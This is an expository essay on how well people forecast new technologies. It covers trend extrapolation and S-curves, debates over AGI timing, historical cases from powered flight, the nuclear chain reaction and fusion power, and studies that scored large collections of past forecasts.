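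Branwen points out that anyone who waits for certainty will find that someone less cautious has already taken the market. Investors also cannot easily bet on a whole technology instead of a company. Of the 272 car companies in 1909, three came out on top, and two of those later went bankrupt. These problems apply to people who stake money on a date. A regulator, or anyone else who only needs to be prepared for a technology, may lose little by being ten years early and a great deal by being ten years late.

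Branwen's evidence has two weaknesses. First, he read Brand's predictions already knowing how things had turned out, and Fischhoff's students overrated what had been foreseeable under the same condition. A loose description of a portable computer looks much more like a smartphone to someone who owns one. Second, he draws most of his cases from ideas that eventually worked, so the failed forecasts among them could only have been wrong about the date. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, said in 2014 that the internet ideas of the 1990s were all correct and just early. Any prediction that has not yet come true could be called early, so the label is justified only after the predicted thing has arrived.

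### Steady trends as a guide to timing

Branwen's pessimism conflicts with the view that technology as a whole advances at a measurable and fairly steady rate. LessWrong's *technological forecasting* cites Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and a database in which Béla Nagy found similar trends for many other technologies. Branwen partly agrees, saying that a trend like Moore's law lets a research agency judge timing "to within a decade or so", although that is far too imprecise for a company founder.

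Trends of this kind partly avoid Popper's argument. A forecaster does not have to know how engineers will make the next generation of chips, only that many teams are trying many approaches and that some have always succeeded so far. Because the trend combines the results of whichever approaches work, it is steadier than progress on any single one.

But a trend gives a date only when combined with a threshold, the level at which the invention becomes possible. If computing power doubles every two years, a forecaster who underestimates the required amount by a factor of ten will predict a date 3.3 doublings too early, or between six and seven years. An underestimate by a factor of a thousand makes the date about 20 years too early. Engineers could estimate fairly well what a pocket videophone would need, but the threshold for AGI depends on methods that researchers may not have discovered yet,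 so Popper's difficulty applies again.

Trends also end. LessWrong notes that the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling, looks just like an exponential. One can say how alike they are. Let E be the value on the exponential and L the ceiling. The usual S-curve, the logistic, is then

S = E / (1 + E/L)

and its shortfall from the exponential, 1 − S/E, works out to exactly S/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling the S-curve is 5% below the exponential, which few real measurements could detect. By the time the gap is obvious, the technology has used up a good part of its growth.

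### Whether the dispute is really about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about AGI really come from other disagreements, such as whether progress in general is an exponential or an S-curve. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that the two camps differ less about the machines than about the history of technology, so technical expertise settles less than politicians suppose. In their view, everyone in the debate must take a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

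Their best example is the long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but says a new one with a steeper curve always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis says overall progress follows an S-curve too. They worked partly from the same data, which Modis had collected. An exponential and an S-curve are nearly identical early on, so the data could not show who was right, and each man relied on his general view of how history unfolds.

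Neither exponential curves nor S-curves have a good record of predicting progress. The historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the acceleration to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

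These failures support Fisher and Severini's point that people choose such curves partly on faith. But they count against the claim that answers to the three questions are "not liable to scientific proof", because Adams and Modis made predictions definite enough to be tested, and those predictions were wrong. On whether innovation is speeding up, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress constant. Human researchers may not be able to sustain that growth for long, but AI systems that did research might, and how much research they can do is a testable technical question.

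The case for AGI also requires less than Fisher and Severini suggest. They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Some of Kurzweil's conclusions do depend on that, but AGI could arrive through slow and steady progress if little progress remains to be made. And if AGI is defined by a list of tasks, a forecaster only has to judge whether a machine can do them, not whether it can have genuine intelligence, which the philosopher John Searle denied.

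Their account fits the longest forecasts best. In 1983, the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity", a transformation of human life by superhuman intelligence, was certain, but that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". It is reasonable to be surer of an outcome than of how it will come about, as the arithmetic of the four sub-problems shows. But that arithmetic gave 19%, and adding more approaches with a 30% chance each would never raise it to 100%. Vinge's certainty must have had another source, plausibly a belief about the direction of history. A forecast for the next two years depends much less on such beliefs, because forecasters can soon correct it using measurements.

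Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help bring it about. If companies and governments think that AGI is inevitable and that the first to build it will gain a great advantage, they will spend more to get there first. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents set his fate in motion by trying to escape a prophecy. A forecast of AGI by 2030 may attract the money that makes that date possible, or it may alarm a government into slowing the work.

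## Case histories: powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and fusion power

People who argue about whether experts can foresee a new technology often cite powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction or fusion power. Flight and the chain reaction arrived sooner than some of their own inventors expected, while fusion power is decades late. Letters, speeches and articles survive from before each outcome, so anyone can check the famous remarks against them. Several remarks are milder than their reputation suggests, and one has no source.

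### What the doubters of flight wrote

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles, made the first powered flights in December 1903. *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908) describes how hopes for flight rose high between 1885 and 1900 and then collapsed. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up. The French government paid for another, which failed, and the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in crashes. By 1900 the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion. People who doubted flight in 1901 had some evidence for their view, since the previous fifteen years of expensive attempts had failed.

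The physicist Lord Kelvin is probably the most quoted of them, for the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known source. When Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society in December 1896, he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was stating his expectations, and gave no argument or date. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, quoted in EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, saying that no aeroplane would "ever be practically successful", so the misquotation is close to his opinion.

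The astronomer Simon Newcomb's mistake is more instructive because he gave his reasons. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, he compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice the other's size in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. He concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man at will required "the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

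The geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. If every dimension doubles, weight grows by 8 and S by 4, so v² has to double and the machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, the power required grows by 8 × 1.4, or about 11. The larger machine therefore needs an engine that gives about 40% more power per pound. That is a demand on engine builders, who were making rapid progress with gasoline engines, and not a barrier.

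Newcomb also assumed that a wing would get its stiffness from the metal. He wanted a sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board, that weighed no more than a ton. The Wrights used two cloth-covered wings, one above the other, and braced them with wooden struts and wire. Experimenters had already developed that structure when Newcomb wrote.

In a second article, in October 1903, he objected that a pilot who slowed down would fall as "a dead mass" and could not land. The evidence available at the time was against him. Lilienthal had glided and landed without an engine in the 1890s, and the Wrights had made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902.

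Yet the same article, as Today in Science History quotes it, called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. Newcomb was wrong about how flight would be achieved, but he expected it within the century, which later writers left out. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said he had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", although the passage it quoted from him covered only known substances, machines and forces.

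The New York Times published the most famous estimate of how long powered flight would take. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896 and then built a full-sized machine for the War Department. On October 7, 1903, it left its launching track with his assistant Charles Manly aboard and fell straight into the Potomac. Two days later the newspaper's editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve useful wings from rudimentary ones, or ten thousand if it started with none. By that standard, mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years".

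This was sarcasm, and the editorial gave no reason for going from thousands of years to millions, but the contempt was real. Langley's machine failed again on December 8, and two days later the newspaper urged him to stop wasting his time. The War Department's final report on his project was more sober. According to *Predictions*, a collection of dated remarks on the website Great Aviation Quotes, the department thought that a useful machine would still take experts years of work and thousands of dollars. That was a fair judgment of Langley's design, but the department knew nothing about the Wrights' work in North Carolina, where they had started assembling their machine on the day of the Times editorial.

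### What the believers expected

Octave Chanute, a retired engineer who had collected what was known about flying machines, thought in 1894 that two types might eventually appear. One would soar with a single operator, and the other, probably somewhat later, would carry several passengers and a motor. He was right about the order, but he also hoped that the wings would restore the machine's balance automatically, leaving the operator "to intervene only to steer or to alight" (*Chanute Experiments*). The Wrights succeeded by giving the pilot constant control of a machine that did not right itself.

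Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, predicted in 1892 that people would fly from Boston to New York. He imagined that the flying machine would rise straight up, hover over its destination and drop a rope so that people on the ground could pull it down.

H. G. Wells wrote in 1901 that a successful aeroplane would have "soared and come home safe and sound" long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950". He was right about the timing, since the Wrights flew in 1903, but wrong to expect that people would apply the invention to war at once. The US Army was still turning the Wrights away in 1905. His forecast was also too broad to help anyone judge whether the aeroplane would arrive in 1903 or 1940, and the five pioneers he named in support of it did not include the Wrights.

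### Which problems turned out to be decisive

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, Wilbur Wright (1901) divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering. He considered wings and power solved to a certain extent, and thought the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had solved balance and steering.

He was right about control. Other designers set the wings in a shallow V or hung the weight far below them so that the machine would return to level like a pendulum, but this also made it swing in gusty air. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body, which worked only for small gliders. The Wrights twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and used the force of the wind to restore balance. Anyone who had glided could see that control was a problem, but Langley and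 Maxim had concentrated on power.

He was also nearly right about the engine. Langley's machine fell in the river even though its engine produced about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights' engine, of broadly similar weight, produced about 12.

In 1901 the Wrights almost doubled the wing area of their glider, from 165 to 308 square feet, but it still lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure implied. Recognized authorities disagreed by 50% even on the pressure a one-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a flat square foot. So the brothers built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5, for a total of more than 900 readings.

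The Wright brothers found that a flat square plate got a stronger push at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so odd that they doubted their own instruments. They checked it by fixing two plates to a weather vane at an angle of 80 degrees to each other. If the result was right, the vane would not stay pointed into the wind, because whichever plate turned slightly further edge-on would get the greater push and turn further still. When they tested it, the vane turned away from the wind as predicted.

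The Wright brothers expected no trouble from the propeller and planned to borrow the theory from shipbuilders. But shipbuilders had only rules of thumb, even after a century of using propellers. The brothers spent several months working out a theory, and sometimes argued until each had adopted the other's position and they disagreed as much as before. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. With a propeller like Langley's, their 12-horsepower engine would have delivered about 6 useful horsepower instead of 8, and the machine might well have stayed on the ground.

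Control was therefore a known problem in 1901, but the brothers discovered the faulty tables and the missing propeller theory only when they tried to build something. Even control was harder than it looked. Their machine still tipped over in some turns, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

When Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal in Paris on November 5, 1908, he admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers were flying two years after that prediction, and Wilbur said the shock had kept him from making predictions ever since. This is perhaps the best-known example of an inventor who failed to foresee his own invention.

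Nobody has produced a 1901 record of the remark, and its wording varies between accounts. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that this would "not be within our lifetime". It adds that Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and *Time* repeats this version as Wilbur's prediction. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so fifty years and "not be within our lifetime" are similar predictions. The thousand-year figure is probably an exaggeration.

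Ordinary hindsight bias is an unlikely explanation for Wilbur's memory, because he remembered having been less farsighted than he was, while the people Fischhoff and Beyth tested remembered having been more so. He may have had other reasons to exaggerate his mistake, since he was telling the story while accepting a medal. But he was certainly discouraged. He wrote that the brothers considered the experiments of 1901 a failure and doubted that they would resume them.

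In May 1900 he wrote to Chanute that he believed flight was possible. On December 29, 1902, he told his friend George Spratt that the brothers were thinking of building a larger machine the next year and that, if all went well, "the next step will be to apply a motor". In the sixteen months since August 1901, his estimate of the time remaining had fallen from about half a century to a year or so, because the 1902 glider, built from the new measurements, flew as calculated. His forecast became accurate when he had a working glider and only one large component left to add.

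### Five years of disbelief

Few people at first believed the news that the Wright brothers had flown. Fred Kelly, their authorized biographer, describes the reaction in Dayton in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*. In the spring of 1904 the Wrights invited the local newspapers to a cow pasture outside the town. About a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired and the machine barely left the ground. One or two returned the next day and saw another failure, and then the reporters stopped coming. Passengers on the local electric railway saw later flights and went to the Dayton Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing. Its former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

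On October 5, 1905, Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Three weeks later the US Army's ordnance board wrote to the brothers that it would take no action until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* blames the doubts on the brothers' secrecy, an explanation Kelly calls an excuse by embarrassed journalists. Both are partly right. The Wrights flew beside a public road and welcomed reporters, but asked them not to take photographs. In October 1905 they stopped flying because crowds had begun to gather, and they did not fly again until May 1908. An editor who became curious in 1906 could interview witnesses but could not watch a flight.

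After the flights of May 1908, Scientific American announced there could be "no further doubt", according to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. That August, Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans, France. Dayton History Books reports that at least one prominent French aviator in the crowd was sure he would fail. In October, the Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's impression of great practical progress. Someone who had correctly predicted flight for 1903 would have looked wrong to most people for almost five years.

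### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's idea

By 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy but had no way of getting out more than they put in. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, discussed this at a meeting of the British Association on September 11. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, says he dismissed hopes of releasing this energy as "moonshine". Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, quotes that week's issue of the journal Nature, which reported that he warned against "the merest moonshine". Rutherford did use the word, then, but retellings usually omit a qualification. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited his verdict to the methods and knowledge physicists had at the time.

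He was right about those methods. Physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them, and protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium with protons of up to about half a million electronvolts, a unit of energy. Each split released 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The energy released was therefore less than a millionth of the energy given to the protons, and no plausible improvement to the accelerator would have made up the difference.

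The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different method the same month. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government profile, Szilard was crossing a London street when he realized that an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed might sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb. The detail about the street comes from his own recollection, but he filed a patent application on the idea in 1934, which supports the approximate date.

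Szilard had worked out the principle of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and few physicists would support a search. By 1938 his experiments with other elements had failed too, and on December 21 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, that there was no longer any point in keeping it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann established that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, an element about half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process that physicists soon called fission and that made the chain reaction possible.

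Fission could easily have been discovered earlier. According to a recollection on the Nuclear Museum's website, Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter with neutrons, had covered his uranium with a thin sheet to block unwanted particles, and the sheet also blocked the fragments of fission. Paul Scherrer in Zurich saw such fragments from thorium but thought his counter was broken. Even a forecaster who understood all the physics known in 1934 could not have predicted whether someone would forget the sheet and detect the fragments.

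### Fermi's ten percent

News of fission reached the United States in January 1939, and Szilard saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. A physicist recalls on Web of Stories that nobody knew then whether a splitting nucleus also emitted new neutrons.

The condition for a chain reaction is simple to write down. Let ν be the average number of neutrons that one fission releases, and p the chance that such a neutron causes another fission, instead of escaping or being absorbed by something else. Then

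k = νp

is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with N₀ fissions, the n-th generation has N₀kⁿ. With k = 0.9, fewer than 1% are left after 50 generations. With k = 1.1, there are 117 times as many as at the start, and with k = 2 about a thousand trillion times as many. Everything depends on whether k is above 1, and in January 1939 ν might have been zero.

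Szilard told the physicist Isidor Rabi about the idea, and Rabi asked Fermi, whose first answer was "Nuts!" When they pressed him, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and hence of a chain reaction, and that by remote he meant ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. This account comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences*, published after his death (Szilard, 1968). Szilard had a sense of history and saved his papers, but this is one participant's memory of a conversation, and it flatters him.

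The story has since become popular in arguments about AI. One retelling is *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is accurate, Fermi's estimate was not foolish. He gave a ten percent chance to something nobody had measured, and he offered no date. He and Szilard disagreed mostly about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down an unlikely result, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the result would happen and taking precautions.

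Experiments settled the factual question within about two months. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found roughly two neutrons per fission, and Fermi's group and a team in Paris also found extra neutrons. The modern figure for the uranium that fissions most readily is about 2.4, so p has to exceed 1/2.4, or about 42%.

Raising p took far longer. More than 99% of natural uranium is a heavier form that mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fermi's team therefore had to slow the neutrons down in very pure graphite, because slow neutrons are more likely to split the rare lighter form. Their first large test assembly, in 1941, reached a k of about 0.87. On December 2, 1942, under the stands of a sports field in Chicago, their pile of graphite and uranium reached a k of about 1.0006.

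By then insiders could forecast well. In January 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, set out a timetable with a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. The reaction came a month early and the bomb six months late. This timetable, too, comes from a later memoir. Compton knew the threshold exactly, had a measured value not far below it, and could name the improvements that would close the gap. He also had a wartime government behind him.

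Even so, the people closest to the work overlooked one way to make a bomb. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft of his recollections, Szilard describes a letter from a physicist named Turner, who pointed out that a reactor would create a new element that might itself undergo fission. "Neither Fermi nor I had thought of this possibility," Szilard said. The element was plutonium, which was used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

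### Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists included Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of Germany's wartime uranium project. The project had never achieved a chain reaction, partly because it relied on scarce heavy water. The Germans had turned away from graphite after a 1941 measurement, probably of an impure sample, suggested that it absorbed too many neutrons.

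On the evening of August 6 their guards told them that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Japan. Heisenberg did not believe it. He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium, and suggested that some amateur in America had given a grand name to a chemical explosive. A fuller BBC bulletin at nine o'clock, with figures for the cost and the workforce, persuaded most of them. That night Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of the rare form of uranium, many times the amount actually needed.

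He then worked on the problem for a week, and on August 14 he gave the others a lecture in which he reduced his estimate of the necessary lump to a sphere several centimeters in radius, which is close to the truth. He also outlined how the bomb could work.

In those eight days, the prisoners at Farm Hall had learned that an atomic bomb could be built, along with a few facts from the news about its scale, but they had received no new physics. That was enough to make an expert return to an estimate he had left uncorrected for years. Anyone who read only the lecture of August 14 would conclude that German physicists had understood the bomb all along.

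The recordings also show how quickly a group can start to invent a more comfortable account of its past. On the first evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because, as a matter of principle, they had not really wanted to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe this. The surviving transcripts are selections, mostly in English translation, so they cannot settle what each man knew in 1942.

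### Fusion and the date that kept moving

Fusion, which powers the sun, joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy.

Bhabha had good reasons. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, which proved that people could cause fusion on Earth. Fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. In the same year as Bhabha's speech, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion reactor would have to achieve.

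The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart, called a plasma. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic meter, half of each kind, T the temperature in units of energy, and τ the time in which the plasma would lose its heat. The plasma holds an energy of 3nT per cubic meter and loses 3nT/τ every second. Fusion happens (n²/4)R times a second, where R is a reaction rate that physicists can measure, and each reaction leaves an energy E in the plasma. In a simplified modern version of Lawson's condition, which ignores radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot if

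(n²/4)RE ≥ 3nT/τ, or nτ ≥ 12T/(RE)

At about 170 million degrees, the threshold for fusion is a product of plasma density and confinement time, n × τ, of roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic meter. Physicists in the mid-1950s could quantify every term that determines this threshold, and they knew it better than anyone has ever known the threshold for AGI.

Fusion researchers could not calculate τ, the energy confinement time, for a machine that nobody had built. Plasma in a magnetic field is turbulent and leaks heat in ways that the early theory did not predict, so they had to build each machine to find out how well it worked. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from the heat of the plasma. Within months his laboratory had established that they did not. Fermi's 10% estimate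 for something that did happen is widely repeated as a lesson about prediction, but Cockcroft's mistake is not.

Later forecasts came from governments and large projects with detailed plans.

| Forecast made | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1955, Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy by about 1975 | A European machine, JET, released over a million watts in 1991; ignition came in 2022 |
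| 1976, US energy agency | A demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, or never on the smallest budget | Funding fell below the smallest budget |
| 1980, US Congress | A demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody built one |
| 2006, ITER, an international reactor in France | First operation in about 2016 | The schedule of 2024 put the start of research in 2034 |
| 2009, National Ignition Facility in California | Ignition by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |

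Bhabha predicted only that a method would be found for the controlled release of fusion energy, and JET arguably achieved this sixteen years after his deadline. People who cite him as an example of hopeless optimism usually have commercial electricity in mind, which he did not mention in the prediction itself.

The American plan of 1976 contained forecasts that depended on funding. The only one tested was that too little money would produce no plant, and it was correct. Political choice may explain part of the delay, as supporters of fusion conclude, but it doesn't explain why the National Ignition Facility, which had its funding and lasers, achieved ignition ten years late. Computer models had predicted that the facility's fuel capsules would ignite, but the real capsules compressed less evenly than the simulated ones.

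Nor would a trend have given the date. Researchers often multiply density, temperature and confinement time into a single score, which has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ in the usual units. From the late 1960s to the 1990s the best score doubled roughly every two years. In the mid-1990s the Japanese machine JT-60U reached half the required value. One more doubling was needed, so the trend pointed to ignition before 2000, and thirty years later no magnetic machine has got there. The next step required a much bigger machine, which became ITER, and the schedule for that slipped eighteen years in eighteen years. (The two dates are not quite comparable, since the new plan starts research with a more complete machine.)

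The lasers achieved ignition on December 5, 2022, delivering 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel that released 3.15. But they had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion yield was about 1% of the electricity used. A power plant would have to do far better, repeat the shot several times a second, breed its own tritium, survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and sell electricity at a price customers would pay. Lawson's condition covers none of these requirements. In 2023 Helion contracted to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and other companies have promised plants for the 2030s. As of December 2026, no fusion plant supplies a grid.

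### What three chosen cases can show

A few cases are enough to refute a universal rule. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty refutes the idea that the people closest to a technology always know when it is near, and so does Wilbur's remark, if he made it. Fusion refutes the opposite idea, that experts are always too cautious. It also shows that a forecast based on a precisely known threshold and a long, steady trend can still get the date wrong.

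The cases cannot show how often experts go wrong. If experts badly misjudged the date of only 37% of technologies, three cases drawn at random would all be misjudgments about 5% of the time (0.37³), so even a random sample of three would leave the true rate very uncertain. People also retell these three because somebody important was wrong, so they are not a random sample.

People show the same bias in choosing which remarks to quote from each case. Wilbur's letter of December 1902 and Compton's timetable of January 1942 were both good forecasts, made about a year before the event by people who had a nearly working machine and knew what it still lacked. Far fewer people quote them than the "fifty years" or "ten percent" remarks.

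## How old technology forecasts score when whole collections are checked

People remember the experts who scoffed at an invention that later worked. Experts have also scoffed at many ideas that failed, but few people repeat those remarks, because a correct prediction of failure makes a dull story. This table shows imaginary counts for 200 proposed machines, each judged by experts.

| Experts' verdict | Machine worked | Machine never worked | Experts right |
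|---|---|---|---|
| It will work | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| It won't work | 10 | 140 | 93% |

These experts are good judges, and their doubts are more reliable than their hopes. But someone who has heard only of the 40 machines that worked will find that all 10 doubters were wrong and all 30 believers were right. A historian of failed technologies would get the opposite impression, because everyone who believed in those machines was wrong.

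The remedy is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out, for instance by taking every prediction in a certain book. An early attempt, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), covered predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so always siding with the doubters would not have helped.

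### Scores from 14% to 76%

Later researchers scored several more collections. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely before 2000, and Albright (2002) reviewed the whole list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Mullins, a member of that team, later checked 435 long-range forecasts from 16 documents for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The resulting report, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), includes a well-known 1964 study in which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation questioned panels of experts.

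In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched for predictions in the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned that work and published the scores in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

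| Scored by | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | 33 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | up to 10 | Event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same collection) | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
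| Mullins | 61 of these, from RAND's 1964 study | 10 or more | Same | 18% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Technology was ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb Research | Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein | 30 or more | Clearly right, as a share of clear results | 44%, 47%, 32% |

(For the RAND study, Mullins lists 11 successes among 61 forecasts, which is 18%, but prints 16.4%, which is 10 out of 61.)

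Much of the range comes from differences in the scoring rules. Mullins and Fye's team allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's span in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. If someone predicted in 1996 that an army would field a weapon in 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely right. Under the 30% rule it would be wrong, because the weapon came about eight years before the earliest accepted date.

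Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways too. They counted a technology if any developed country had built and tested it, put it on sale or tried it in the field. Ten senior civilian scientists of the US Army judged the forecasts about two years before 2020. But the researchers removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the forecasters sound surer than they had been. They also tried a looser standard, which required only that a forecast had pointed to research that was still active and promising. By that standard 89% of the forecasts passed, but a forecast of fusion power would also have passed in every decade since the 1950s.

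Some of the predictions were also easy. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, and Soviet tanks could already fire missiles guided by a laser beam in the 1980s.

### How sure the forecasters were

A score of 45% would be respectable for someone who had given each innovation an even chance, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much more confident. They wrote that responsible people saw a great likelihood of each innovation arriving by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant probabilities that high. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought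 the first hundred were all more likely than that, they gave each one a probability above 83%.

Kahn and Wiener knew something about the future, since 45 of their hundred forecasts came true, but their confidence was too high to take literally. A reader who gave every forecast a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Lower scores are better, and a reader who ignored the book and gave every forecast 50% would have scored 0.25.

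### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts about computing and communications did best in several collections. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions in those fields were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. The best-rated predictions across all fields included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference, with an average score of 0.87 for sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright explains the difference by noting that computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, which anyone could see in 1967.

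The effect of the time horizon is less clear. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew, but in the later study the success rates were 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. The rates may have stayed level partly because the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen, so errors can grow with the horizon without lowering the success rate. But Fye's team used the same rule and found a success rate of only 14% beyond ten years, so the choice of documents probably matters too. Open Philanthropy had picked its documents partly for their analytical rigor.

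In Mullins's collection, forecasts of dates had a success rate of 48% when they extrapolated numerical trends and 16% when they relied on expert opinion. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, the RAND study, so the 16% is roughly that study's success rate. The forecasts from numerical trends came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Because documents that used the same method differed so much, nobody can say how much of the gap between methods is due to the methods themselves.

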